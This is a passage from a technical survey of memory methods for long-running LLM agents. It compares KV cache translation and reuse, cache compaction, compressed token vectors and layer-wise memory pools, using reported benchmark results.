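Here $X$ contains the source model's keys or values for about 128,000 sample tokens, and $Y$ contains the receiving model's keys or values for the same tokens. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable. Fitting a map takes 47 to 87 minutes on eight GPUs.

Translating a cache was 2.7 to 25 times faster than having the larger model reread the text. Qwen3 32B kept 97.6% of its normal accuracy, averaged over five benchmarks, when it used a cache translated from Qwen3 14B. Llama 3.1 70B kept 72.8% with a cache from Llama 3.1 8B, and the receiving models in two Ministral pairs kept less than 45%.

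Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The Llama pair kept 94.4% of its accuracy on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending to a short passage, but only 18.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps. HellaSwag is multiple choice, so guessing accounts for part of the gap. Even so, a translated cache that is good enough for choosing an ending may be useless for longer reasoning.

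An agent that works for months will also outlive the model version it started with. Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026), in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, tested what happens when a new version uses the old version's cache without translation. They filled a 32,000-token prompt with pairs of single-token keys and values, then asked the model for the value paired with a given key.

| Update | Accuracy with new model's own cache | Accuracy with old model's cache | Correct answers lost by reuse |
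|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 to 5.3 | 86.5% | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to its October version | 97.9% | 97.9% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash to its July version | 25.5% | 31.3% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B to its 2507 version | 55.2% | 13.0% | 78.3% |

The first two rows suggest that some saved caches can stay useful after an update. In the third row, accuracy rose because the older model was better at this test, but the new model still missed 13 of the 49 questions it would have answered correctly on its own. An operator can't tell which kind of update a new release is without testing it.

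Tao and colleagues tested only the third of these updates on ordinary questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, reusing the cache cut the wait for the first token by a factor of five but lowered the score from 69.3 to 66.3. On 2WikiMQA, a similar test, the score fell from 61.7 to 54.7. With short prompts of about 1,700 tokens, loading the cache took longer than reprocessing the text.

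An old cache can also change how a new model behaves. Tao and colleagues gave the lookup test to an early version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash that had not been trained to follow instructions. With its own cache, it usually repeated the question and scored 0%. With the finished model's cache and its own weights unchanged, it scored 91.2% on prompts of 2,000 tokens. The cache carried over both the facts and the finished model's processing of the instruction to return only the value. If a company updates a model to change how it follows instructions, reusing old caches may therefore bring back some of the old behaviour.

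## The case for shrinking the cache instead of summarising in words

A model that summarises an agent's history has to predict what will matter later. Supporters of compact caches propose instead replacing the full KV cache with a smaller set of keys and values that has nearly the same effect on the model. If the effect is close enough, the model can answer any later question as though the whole text were still in its context.

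Summaries can fail badly on dense material. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (Zweiger, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries on LongHealth, a set of multiple-choice questions about long patient records. Models given only a summary did no better than models given no records.

### Keeping old entries or making new ones

The simplest way to shrink a cache is selection, which keeps some of the original entries and deletes the rest. SnapKV keeps the earlier entries that the last few tokens of the prompt attend to most. This works well when the prompt ends with the user's question, but a memory has to work for future questions. KVzip therefore has the model repeat the whole document and keeps the entries that receive the most attention during the repetition.

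Synthesis makes new entries that can each combine information from many tokens. The table compares the two approaches on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. The scores, from Zweiger and colleagues, range from 0 to 1 and measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer. The model, Qwen3-4B, scored 0.444 with the full paper and 0.104 without it.

| Method | 20% of tokens kept | 10% | 5% | 1% |
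|---|---|---|---|---|
| KVzip (selection) | 0.438 | 0.411 | 0.220 | 0.127 |
| Attention Matching (synthesis) | 0.435 | 0.428 | 0.416 | 0.338 |
| Text summary | – | 0.283 | 0.219 | – |

Selection is as good as synthesis until the cache gets very small, then falls almost to the score without the paper.

The percentages count tokens, which makes the caches look smaller than they are in bytes. At 5%, the cache of a 5,000-token paper still takes about 37 megabytes, compared with about 20 kilobytes for the text. A compact cache saves GPU memory and attention computation while the model is answering, but it takes far more disk space than the text.

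The summaries also came from fixed prompts. The AI company Applied Compute uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write notes that a later reader can use, and such notes would be a stronger competitor to a shrunken cache.

### Training a cache on conversations about the document

In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) train the cache itself. They freeze the model and fill a small cache with the keys and values of the document's first $p$ tokens, where $p$ is the chosen cache size. Gradient descent then adjusts these keys and values until the small cache can replace the whole document. On LongHealth, a cache that started from the document scored 55.3%, compared with 29.9% for one that started from random numbers.

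Training the cache on the document's own text gives poor results. A cache trained this way could reproduce a financial report almost perfectly with 107 times less memory, but the model then answered other kinds of questions badly.

Eyuboglu and colleagues use a method called self-study instead. The system gives the model a piece of the document, between 512 and 4,096 tokens long, and a general instruction, such as to ask a question or request a summary. One copy of the model writes the opening message and another replies. Distillation then trains the cache on these conversations, using a teacher that has the piece of text in its context and a student that has only the cache.

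Averaged over several long-document benchmarks, these caches matched the quality of the full text with 38.6 times less memory, and a server could generate up to 26.4 times as many tokens per second. The memory saving was at most about 10 times on patient records and 100 times on research papers.

Self-study works through a document in pieces, so the document can be longer than the context window. Llama 8B, which has a 128,000-token window, used a cache trained on a 484,000-token textbook of Kalamang, a language with few speakers. It translated from Kalamang better with this cache than with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in its context.

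Separately trained caches can also be used together. Eyuboglu and colleagues joined the caches of two companies' annual reports without further training and asked questions that required both. The model gave the correct answers a higher probability than it did with either cache alone, or with as much of the two reports as fit in its context window. This is encouraging for an agent that has the port number in one cache and the firewall rule in another, although the test did not check whether the answers the model generated were right.

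The main drawback is the amount of compute that training takes. Training a good cache for Llama 8B took about 30 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. When Zweiger and colleagues ran the same software, they needed about 5 GPU-hours for an article of 7,000 tokens and 15 for 60,000 tokens of patient records. That might be worthwhile for a law firm whose staff question the same archive every day. An agent's transcript changes at every step, so the cache would be out of date before training finished.

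### Fitting a cache with least squares

Zweiger and colleagues avoid gradient descent by using a property of attention. When a query attends to two blocks of text, such as an old history and a new question, the result is a weighted average of each block's output. Each block's weight depends on its attention mass, which is the sum of the exponentiated scores between the query and the block's keys. A compact cache therefore only has to reproduce the old block's output and mass for each query.

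Let the original cache have $T$ keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$, and let the compact cache have $t$ keys $c_r$ and values $u_r$. Leaving out the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the two conditions are

$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{q\cdot k_j}\,v_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{q\cdot k_j}}\ \approx\ \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{t} e^{q\cdot c_r+\beta_r}\,u_r}{\sum_{r=1}^{t} e^{q\cdot c_r+\beta_r}}$$

$$\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{q\cdot k_j}\ \approx\ \sum_{r=1}^{t} e^{q\cdot c_r+\beta_r}$$

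The bias $\beta_r$ is one extra number per entry that lets a compact entry count for several original ones. Without it, the masses can't match for every query. For example, a query of all zeros gives every key a weight of 1, so the original mass is $T$ but the compact mass is only $t$.

A block of four entries shows what the bias and the new values each do. Suppose the values are 10, 20, 40 and 60 (in a real model they are vectors). The first two entries share a key that the query gives a weight of 3, and the last two share a key that it gives a weight of 1. The mass is 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8, and the output is (3×10 + 3×20 + 40 + 60)/8 = 23.75.

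Keeping only the entries with values 10 and 40, unchanged, reduces the block's mass to 4 and its output to (3×10 + 40)/4 = 17.5. If the text that follows has a mass of 8, the block's share of the attention falls from a half to a third. Adding a bias of log 2 to both entries doubles their weights and restores the mass to 8, but the output is still 17.5. Replacing the values with 15 and 50, the averages of the original pairs, restores the output to (6×15 + 2×50)/8 = 23.75. This compact cache is exact for every query because the keys in each pair are identical. Real keys differ, so a real compact cache is only approximate.

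*ARC-KV* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in the cache of Llama 3.1 8B. Every test kept the same 5% of entries. With those entries unchanged, the relative error in the attention output was 0.88. Fitting the biases did not reduce it, but fitting new values as well lowered it to 0.35.

To build the cache, the system first collects reference queries by having the model repeat the document and respond to a few general prompts. It chooses keys from the original cache, then finds the biases by least squares, with the weights $e^{\beta_r}$ restricted to positive numbers. The new values $U$ then come from a single formula:

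$$U=(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

Each row of $X$ contains the attention weights that one reference query gives to the compact entries, and the same row of $Y$ contains the full cache's output for that query. The quality of the fit depends on how closely the reference queries match the ones the model will produce later, and random reference queries gave worse results.

On QuALITY, which asks multiple-choice questions about texts of 5,000 to 8,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B scored 71.1% with the full text, 65.0% with a cache 50 times smaller and 36.8% with no text. Cartridges did better than Attention Matching on LongHealth with a cache 100 times smaller, probably because gradient descent can create keys that no original token had. Attention Matching also doesn't work on the compressed per-token vectors that DeepSeek's models store.

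Zweiger and colleagues report compaction by up to 50 times "in seconds on some datasets", but only the simpler variants are that fast. For 60,000 tokens of patient records, the measured stages total about 15 seconds if the system keeps the keys with the highest attention. The most accurate variant picks keys one by one and generates extra conversations, which takes about 12 minutes. When Shen and colleagues kept a fifth of the entries from 64,000 tokens, the key search alone took over 15 hours. They replaced the search with a small network, trained once for each model, that picks the keys. On QuALITY, this reduced compaction time from 960 seconds to 37, with slightly higher accuracy.

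A fast method can also run during a task. In a small test on competition mathematics, Qwen3-4B solved 13 of 30 problems when it could generate up to 8,192 tokens with an ordinary cache. It solved the same number when the system capped the cache at 2,048 entries and compacted it up to six times.

### Producing a cache in one pass

In *Still*, O'Neill, Sandomirsky and colleagues (2026) train a compressor once for each model and then use it on any document. They work at Baseten, which runs AI models for customers and would profit from smaller caches.

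Still adds a small network to each layer, with one learned query for every entry in the compact cache. These queries attend to the full cache, and the network turns the results into new keys and values. The network first removes the position-dependent rotation from the keys, because combining rotated keys would confuse content with position. The compressor for Qwen3-4B has about 50 million parameters, 1% of the model's total. It was trained by distillation on about 120,000 multiple-choice questions about financial filings, books, legal documents and code. Once trained, it produces a compact cache for a new document in a single pass, without any fitting to that document.

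The table gives accuracy on questions about the same four kinds of document, at two lengths and two compression ratios.

| Method | 8,000 tokens, 8× | 8,000 tokens, 50× | 64,000 tokens, 8× | 64,000 tokens, 50× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still | 81.0% | 62.0% | 67.3% | 44.0% |
| Attention Matching | 80.0% | 50.0% | 59.3% | 16.7% |
| SnapKV | 66.0% | 47.0% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| KVzip (fewer documents) | 56.0% | 25.0% | – | – |
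| Text summary | 58.0% | 45.0% | 34.7% | 32.0% |

On the long documents at 50×, an ordinary summary beat both Attention Matching and SnapKV. Attention Matching scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so the damaged cache may have stopped the model from answering in the required form. Training on questions much like those in the test gave Still an advantage, so its lead over these methods is hard to interpret.

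O'Neill and colleagues used RULER to measure how much that training matters. RULER is a suite of synthetic tests in which a model has to find planted facts, follow chains of variables or pick out frequent words in a long text. With 32,000 tokens of text and 2,048 entries, Still's score was 48.7% after training on RULER tasks and 37.2% after training on the ordinary questions.

Because compaction takes only one pass, the system can repeat it as new text arrives. A compressor trained on sequences of 8,000 tokens scored 51.0% on texts of 32,000 tokens, but only 1.5% on texts of 128,000 tokens, where it had to run 128 times in succession. One trained on sequences of 32,000 tokens scored 39.2% on the 128,000-token texts. Repeated compaction was much worse at preserving exact strings, such as port numbers, and scores were close to zero on tests of recalling a planted fact.

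O'Neill and colleagues also tried the compact cache in vLLM, a widely used inference engine. For a 64,000-token text, the cache shrank from 9.0 gibibytes to 0.18. The first token took 6.8 seconds to arrive instead of 3.1, because the model still had to process the whole text before the compressor could start. Later tokens came at about the same speed. The smaller cache therefore leaves room for more users on one GPU, but doesn't give any of them a faster answer.

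### Latent Compaction

In *Latent Compaction with Test-Time Training*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) return to training a separate cache for each document, but they begin with the two targets of Attention Matching. They train only the cache, and the weights of the model, usually Qwen3-1.7B, stay frozen.

For a document of about 4,000 tokens compressed 32×, each attention head gets 128 cache entries on average. About 96 are original entries with the highest scores from KVZip+, a refined version of KVzip. Eight more receive strong attention, and the other 24 have keys chosen to be as unlike one another as possible.

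The model then responds to 480 generic prompts about the document, each combining one of 24 requests with one of 20 instructions on how to respond. One prompt, for example, is a request for a short summary of the document's main subject and structure. The prompts are the same for every document and contain none of the test questions.

Training has two stages. Attention fitting works on one layer at a time, using the queries that the model produced during those responses. It minimises

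$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{MSE}(A_{\text{compact}},A_{\text{full}})+\mathrm{MSE}(\log Z_{\text{compact}},\log Z_{\text{full}})$$

where $A$ is the attention output, $Z$ is the attention mass and MSE is the mean squared error, with each quantity rescaled to a standard range. The KVZip+ entries stay fixed during this stage. Distillation then adjusts every entry so that the model predicts the same next tokens as it would with the full cache. Each stage makes 1,000 updates, for every layer in attention fitting and for the whole cache in distillation.

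On one RULER test at 32× compression, Latent Compaction reached 96.7% accuracy and KVZip+ reached 40.0%. The results are more striking on Phonebook Lookup, where each document is a list of invented ten-letter names and ten-digit phone numbers, and the model has to give the number for a name. The table shows accuracy at 16× compression for the full method and for versions that each leave out one part.

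| Version | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.75% | 83.75% | 70.50% |
| Without distillation | 81.00% | 68.25% | 62.75% |
| Without the attention-mass target | 42.50% | 38.00% | 29.00% |
| Without attention fitting | 13.75% | 13.25% | 14.75% |

A summary one-sixteenth the length of the phone book could not list all the numbers, and none of the generic prompts was about a particular number. This is the best evidence that a compact cache can preserve details nobody thought to ask about. But with 16,000 tokens, the model still got about 30% of the numbers wrong.

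The experiments also help explain how Still can work without biases. In a weaker version of Latent Compaction, removing the biases lowered accuracy by at most three points. Giving the old cache and the new text equal weight, regardless of their attention mass, lowered accuracy almost to zero. Attention mass matters, but a method that can also change the keys seems to recover most of it without a separate bias.

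The advantage disappears when the cache gets small enough. At the highest compression ratios, text summaries did better than Latent Compaction on RULER, and at 64× and beyond every compressed method scored close to zero on Phonebook Lookup. On LongBench, which uses natural documents, Latent Compaction beat text summaries at every ratio from 4× to 32×, but at 4× it roughly matched KVZip+.

The comparisons also have gaps. Chen and colleagues did not test Cartridges, the most similar earlier method, and they used a simpler variant of Attention Matching. They tested only small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and used 20 documents per length for each RULER task. Their compression ratios are based on the number of cache entries, and they did not measure savings in memory or time. Preparing a cache for one document takes 480 generated responses and thousands of training updates, whereas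 a data-centre GPU could reprocess the document in under a second.

### Questions about something else

An agent that keeps a compact cache loaded will often work on steps unrelated to the cache's contents. *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, found that trained caches interfere with unrelated answers more than the full document does. With these caches loaded, models lost some general knowledge and followed instructions less reliably. They sometimes attributed unrelated answers to the stored document or invented quotations from it. Selection caused the least interference, and Attention Matching fell between selection and trained caches.

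The likely cause is self-study, because every training conversation is about the document and so none trains the cache to leave answers on other subjects unchanged. Eyuboglu and colleagues had noticed only a small drop in accuracy on a general-knowledge test, from 54.7% to 54.3%, as they made the cache larger.

Laguna and colleagues tried two remedies, and both reduced the interference while keeping the cache useful for questions about the document. One mixes general questions into the training, with a teacher that doesn't have the document. The other leaves the cache unchanged and adds a router, which compares each question with known examples and removes the cache if the question looks unrelated. A router could remove a memory that an agent needs, because a request doesn't always resemble the memory it depends on. In the password-reset test from *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, the request never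 mentioned the rule about rate limits, so a router might have removed the cache that contained it.

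## The case for compressed tokens

Supporters of compressed tokens want to store much less data than a compact cache does, since the cache stores keys and values for every layer. They keep only a few input vectors, which the model can usually read without a special cache or changes to its attention. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, one cache entry takes about 147 kilobytes and one input vector takes about 8 kilobytes.

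A vector can also, in principle, hold far more than a word. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, compare how many bits each can carry. For $n$ tokens from a vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$, and $m$ vectors with $d$ usable numbers that each take $B$ distinguishable values, the limits are

$$C_{\text{text}}=n\log_2|\mathcal{V}|,\qquad C_{\text{latent}}=m\,d\log_2 B$$

A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers, each with 16 distinguishable values, could carry 16,384 bits, about as much as 950 tokens. The main systems so far pack between 4 and about 40 tokens into each vector and still lose information. The hard part is training one network to write such vectors and another to read them.

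### Carrying memory from segment to segment

Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev (2022), in *Recurrent Memory Transformer*, cut a long text into segments and gave the model a small set of memory vectors to carry from each segment to the next. The model reads segment $x_\tau$ with the current memory $m_\tau$ on both sides of it:

$$[\,m_\tau;\ x_\tau;\ m_\tau\,]\ \xrightarrow{\ \text{Transformer}\ }\ [\ \cdot\ ;\ \cdot\ ;\ m_{\tau+1}\,]$$

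The words in the segment can attend to the copy of the memory in front of them. The copy at the end can attend to the whole segment, and its outputs become the memory for the next segment. The transformer needs no new parts.

Bulatov and colleagues trained the whole model to predict the next token, the usual language-model objective. Gradients flowed back through the memory vectors across up to four earlier segments, so training favored storing information that helped with later predictions. Their main test was WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. With segments of 50 tokens, a model without memory had a perplexity of 39.05, and adding ten memory vectors lowered it to 26.37. Transformer-XL, an earlier design, reached a similar 26.54 by caching 800 internal state vectors, one for each of the previous 50 tokens in each of its 16 layers.

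The drawback is that the memory never grows, so each new segment has to fit into the same few vectors as everything the model has already read. With 60 vectors, the model copied sequences perfectly up to a total length of 720 tokens, then began to make mistakes.

Chevalier, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts*, removed this limit by keeping the vectors from every segment. Their AutoCompressors turn each segment of up to 2,048 tokens into 50 summary vectors, a ratio of about 41. Before reading segment $i$, the model receives the summary vectors of all earlier segments, $\sigma_{<i}$. The loss is again next-token prediction, over all $N$ tokens of the document:

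$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\log p\big(x^i_t\mid x^i_1,\dots,x^i_{t-1},\ \sigma_{<i}\big)$$

For Llama-2 7B, they trained only a LoRA adapter and the embeddings of the 50 summary tokens, which a single GPU could handle.

Chevalier and colleagues measured perplexity on the last 2,048 tokens of 8,192-token documents. Perplexity was 5.40 with no earlier context and 5.07 with 150 vectors standing for the preceding 6,144 tokens. A model trained to read longer plain text reached 5.06 with only the last 512 of those tokens and 4.76 with all of them. By this measure, the 150 vectors were worth about 512 tokens of text, so the useful compression was closer to 3:1 than to 41:1.

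The vectors did better with worked examples. Chevalier and colleagues compressed examples for 11 classification and multiple-choice tasks. On eight of them, the vectors led to higher accuracy than 750 tokens of plain-text examples. On AG News, where the model sorts news stories by topic, accuracy was 87.6% with 100 vectors and 81.2% with the plain text. The count of eight favors the vectors because it uses the best of three memory sizes for each task. Still, the result makes sense, because a model can learn the pattern in the examples without their exact wording.

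### Forcing an instruction through one token

Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, used the attention mask to make a model compress its own instructions. They inserted a "gist" token after the instruction and stopped all later tokens from attending to anything before it. Suppose the instruction is "Reply in French" and the user's text is "Good morning". With one gist token between them, the six-token mask looks like this, where a tick means that the token on the left can attend to the token at the top:

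| | Reply | in | French | gist | Good | morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reply** | ✓ | | | | | |
| **in** | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| **French** | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| **gist** | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| **Good** | | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| **morning** | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

An ordinary mask would also have ticks in the six empty cells at the bottom left. Without them, the gist position is the model's only source for the instruction to answer in French. During training, the model therefore has to store the instruction there or get the answer wrong.

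Mu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 130,000 examples of instructions and responses, with the usual next-token loss. The change to the mask took about ten lines of code. After training, the system keeps the keys and values at the gist position and discards the instruction. A gist token is therefore a very small key-value cache that the model produces in one pass. Storing keys and values may be an advantage. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) reports that in *500xCompressor*, a later system, they preserved more information than input vectors at extreme compression ratios.

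One gist token replaced instructions that averaged 26 tokens. To test quality, Mu and colleagues had ChatGPT choose between answers from the gist model and answers from a model given the full instruction, so a 50% win rate means equal quality. The gist version of LLaMA-7B won 49.7% of comparisons on new instructions similar to the training set and 45.8% on harder, human-written ones. With human judges, it won 52.3% on a sample of the harder set. Using up to ten gist tokens instead of one made little difference.

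Some failures involved exact wording. When one instruction listed "Arts & Culture" among the allowed categories, a gist model answered "Culture". A gist token also made each step only about 1% faster than ordinary caching of the full instruction, because the model spends most of its computation on new tokens. The stronger argument for gist tokens is space, since a server can store 26 times as many instructions.

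### Training vectors to reproduce the passage

Gist tokens and summary vectors work only in a model that has learned to use them. In *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model*, Ge, Hu and colleagues (2023) aimed to produce vectors that an unmodified model could read. Their system, ICAE, builds its encoder and decoder from the same language model. The encoder is a copy of the model with a LoRA adapter. It reads a passage of up to 512 tokens followed by 128 learned memory tokens, and its outputs at those 128 positions are the compressed passage. The decoder is the original, frozen model, which receives the 128 vectors in place of the text.

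The main training task is to make the decoder repeat the passage $c$ from the vectors $\tilde m_1,\dots,\tilde m_k$:

$$\max_{\text{LoRA},\,e_m}\ P\big(c\mid \tilde m_1,\dots,\tilde m_k;\ \Theta_{\text{LLM}}\big)$$

Only the adapter and the memory-token embeddings $e_m$ change during training, and they add about 1% to the number of parameters. Ge and colleagues combined this task with continuing the passage, in roughly equal parts, because the combination worked better than either task alone. They then fine-tuned the encoder on 240,000 examples, each containing a passage, a prompt and a response.

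At this fourfold compression, Llama-7B reproduced ordinary passages with a BLEU score of 99.1. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and 100 is a perfect match. The errors resembled those of a person reciting from memory. For example, the model reproduced "The results prove" as "The experimental evidence proves". On random tokens, the score fell to 0.2. The encoder apparently stores what the decoder couldn't have guessed, which in random text is every token. Port numbers and passwords are closer to random text than to prose, so the model may reproduce them poorly.

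With prompts about the passage, the vectors beat a 128-token summary by GPT-4 in 34.1% of comparisons and lost in 17.6%, with the rest tied. This is good evidence that vectors can hold more information than words in the same number of positions. Against the full passage, however, the same model with vectors won 19.6% of comparisons and lost 45.4%. Larger models compressed better. Using vectors to continue a passage raised perplexity by 0.49 for Llama-7B and by 0.30 for Llama-2 13B. Supporters can reasonably hope this trend continues, though Ge and colleagues tested nothing larger.

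### NextMem's reversible facts

In *NextMem*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to the facts an agent collects. They argue that such facts need lossless storage, so the agent should be able to turn the vectors back into text. NextMem uses Qwen3-8B with two LoRA adapters, one for encoding and one for decoding. It generates its vectors one at a time, feeding each back in before computing the next, whereas ICAE produces all its vectors in one pass. NextMem compresses up to 240 tokens into 15 vectors, a ratio of up to 16.

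Training has two stages. In the first stage, the model sees a passage and a marker and learns to write the passage again. This trains the decoder, which then stays frozen. In the second stage, the encoder replaces the first 16 tokens of the passage with one vector, and the decoder has to recover the missing words. Once the encoder has learned this, it replaces 32 tokens with two vectors, and so on up to 15 vectors. At each step, the loss counts only the words that the vectors replaced. On RACE, a set of passages from English exams, skipping these gradual steps lowered the word overlap with the original from 0.855 to 0.739.

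NextMem rounds every number in the vectors to one of 16 fixed levels and stores a scale for each dimension. This reduces 15 vectors of 4,096 numbers from about 123 kilobytes to 35. The original 240 tokens take about 1 kilobyte as text, so even the compressed vectors need about 36 times as much disk space. But if the agent reads the 15 vectors directly, the model has one-sixteenth as many context positions to process and cache.

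The quantised version reconstructs text almost as well as the full one. The table gives BLEU scores out of 100. The texts are short supporting facts from HotpotQA, Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, and long conversations from LoCoMo and LongMemEval.

| Method | HotpotQA | RACE | SQuAD | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NextMem | 96.3 | 70.0 | 75.8 | 90.6 | 87.8 |
| NextMem, quantised | 96.1 | 69.8 | 74.4 | 90.7 | 86.9 |
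| ICAE | 57.8 | 35.0 | 45.0 | 47.3 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 24.3 | 23.7 | 18.6 | 31.4 | 27.1 |

The comparison overstates NextMem's advantage. The ICAE tested was a public version built on a different model, Mistral-7B, and fine-tuned to answer prompts, which may explain why it scored so far below the 99.1 that Ge and colleagues reported. DeepSeek-OCR reads text from images, and Zhang and colleagues gave it very small images so that it would use only 16 vectors. DyPRAG, which turns passages into LoRA adapters, scored zero, but it is designed to answer questions, not to repeat text.

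A high score can also hide serious errors. Zhang and colleagues encoded a 190-word biography, about the longest NextMem can handle. The reconstruction changed the subject's city from Los Angeles to San Francisco, her car from a Tesla Model 3 to a Model S, and her pet from a cat to a bunny. NextMem reconstructed a 91-word version almost perfectly. An agent reading the longer reconstruction would have no sign that anything was wrong.

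The more serious problem for NextMem is that the model can't make much use of the vectors until it has decoded them. Zhang and colleagues asked questions about the stored passages and measured the share of correct answers:

| What the model reads | HotpotQA | SQuAD | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 93.5% | 93.4% | 69.9% | 69.7% |
| ICAE vectors | 85.7% | 77.8% | 54.1% | 49.7% |
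| NextMem vectors | 51.8% | 32.2% | 28.7% | 19.7% |
| Text decoded from ICAE | 82.3% | 70.7% | 52.2% | 50.3% |
| Text decoded from NextMem | 80.7% | 75.7% | 54.1% | 54.0% |

ICAE used 128 vectors to NextMem's 15 and was fine-tuned to answer questions from them, whereas NextMem was trained only to reconstruct text. Decoding NextMem's vectors produces text as long as the original, so the agent no longer saves context space and has a less accurate copy of a file it could have kept. The vectors can also serve as a search index. On LongMemEval, searching with them put a relevant passage in the top five for 82.2% of questions, compared with 89.6% for BGE, a model built for search.

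### Compressed tokens in working agents

Reconstruction may be the wrong goal for an agent, which needs to act correctly and rarely has to recite. Liu, Zhou and colleagues built their compressor, Coca-Cola, around this idea. After each web search, a small language model reads the results together with the task and the agent's latest reasoning. An adapter turns its output into 128 vectors in the agent's input space. The agent is frozen, and training pushes its next action with the vectors towards its next action with the full text:

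$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_{\text{KL}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{full}}\,\|\,p_{\text{latent}}\big)+\lambda_{\text{CE}}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y_{t+1},p_{\text{latent}}\big)$$

The cross-entropy term (CE) also rewards the action $y_{t+1}$ that the agent took in the recorded run. Across four question sets and two pairs of models, Liu and colleagues cut the agent's tokens by 70% to 89%, and its answers improved in every case. On HotpotQA, exact matches with the reference answer rose from 11.0% to 25.7% for an agent running Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Most of that gain came from removing clutter, since an ordinary text summary of the results reached 23.1%.

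Coca-Cola has access to the agent's current goal when it compresses, an advantage that a long-term memory lacks. Liu and colleagues also trained a version that received only the search results. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, this version gave exact answers 18.3% of the time, compared with 23.5% for the full method and 21.5% with no compression. A memory that an agent writes for a later, unknown task is closer to the weaker version.

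Agents that act through software need exact strings as well as meaning. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces ASTC, a method that compresses only part of each tool's output. ASTC needs no training, but it works only in models that combine attention with recurrent layers, which carry a running state through the text. Partway through the model, it finds tokens whose content the running state already predicts, then averages those tokens in groups. Identifiers, numbers and other exact values that it recognises stay as ordinary tokens.

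He and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks in simulated apps.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No compression | 32.1% |
| ASTC | 33.3% |
| ASTC, deleting the selected tokens instead of averaging them | 32.7% |
| ASTC without protection for exact values | 20.8% |
| LCLM, a separately trained compressor | 6.5% |

Protecting exact values made a large difference, but using averaged vectors worked only slightly better than deleting the same tokens. LCLM's result may reflect a more basic failure, which would weaken it as evidence against trained compressors. On another of the benchmarks, LCLM got every answer wrong and generated only 0.2% as many tokens as the uncompressed agent, so it had probably stopped producing answers.

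Memory vectors can also supplement the text. *Memorilla* (2026) reports an experiment with TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, in which a frozen Qwen3-4B read its full history plus vectors from a memory module trained by reinforcement learning. The share of games it won at least once in three attempts rose from 25.0% to 37.5%, and it got stuck in loops less often. It did slightly worse with an untrained module than with none, so the extra input positions alone don't explain the gain. The experiment is evidence that learned vectors can guide an agent, but it barely tests whether they can replace its notes, because the agent still read the whole history.

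### Why few agents use them

Compressed tokens tie a memory to one model. A vector has meaning only in the input space of the model whose gradients shaped it, and another model may use vectors of a different length. Liu and colleagues had to train a separate adapter for each agent. A team that switches models needs a new compressor and has to run all its old notes through it, so it still has to keep the text.

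The compressor also adds work. *FlashMem* (2026) points out that a separate memory encoder has to read the agent's history again and maintain its own cache. This is worthwhile only if agents reuse the vectors often.

Most developers can't use compressed tokens, because commercial APIs generally accept text, images and files but offer no way to insert vectors into the model's input. Training a compressor is even harder, because gradients have to pass through the model's layers even when the model is frozen, and API customers can't access those layers. Compressed tokens are therefore practical mainly for teams that run open-weight models on their own hardware. A provider could train a compressor for its own models and offer it through a text interface, but customers couldn't directly see what the compressor had kept.

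## The case for a memory pool that the model learns to read

A text search returns a few passages, and the model never sees the rest. This works when one passage contains the answer, but not when the evidence is scattered, as when a user's tastes show only in small remarks across a hundred conversations. *Memorilla* argues that all text-based systems, however elaborate, share this limit because they ultimately put selected text into the context. Supporters of memory pools want to keep a lasting store of vectors for the whole history and train a network to read it, so that each answer can draw on many entries at once.

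*M+* (Wang, Krotov and colleagues, 2025) adds that gradients can pass through a store of vectors, so training can adjust how the model writes and reads its memory based on whether it gets the later text right.

### A pool in every layer

*MEMORYLLM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) adds a pool of 7,680 vectors to each of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers, about a billion numbers in total. During generation, every token attends to the whole pool as well as to the text in the context window.

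To store a new passage, each layer processes it together with the newest 256 vectors in that layer's pool. The layer's last 256 outputs become the new memory vectors. The system then deletes 256 old vectors at random to make room for them. An update takes one pass through the model and no gradient steps.

Random deletion leads to exponential forgetting. If each update deletes $K$ of the $N$ vectors in a layer, any given vector survives with probability $1-K/N$. The expected share of a passage's vectors that remain after $t$ more updates is therefore

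$$s(t)=\left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)^{t}$$

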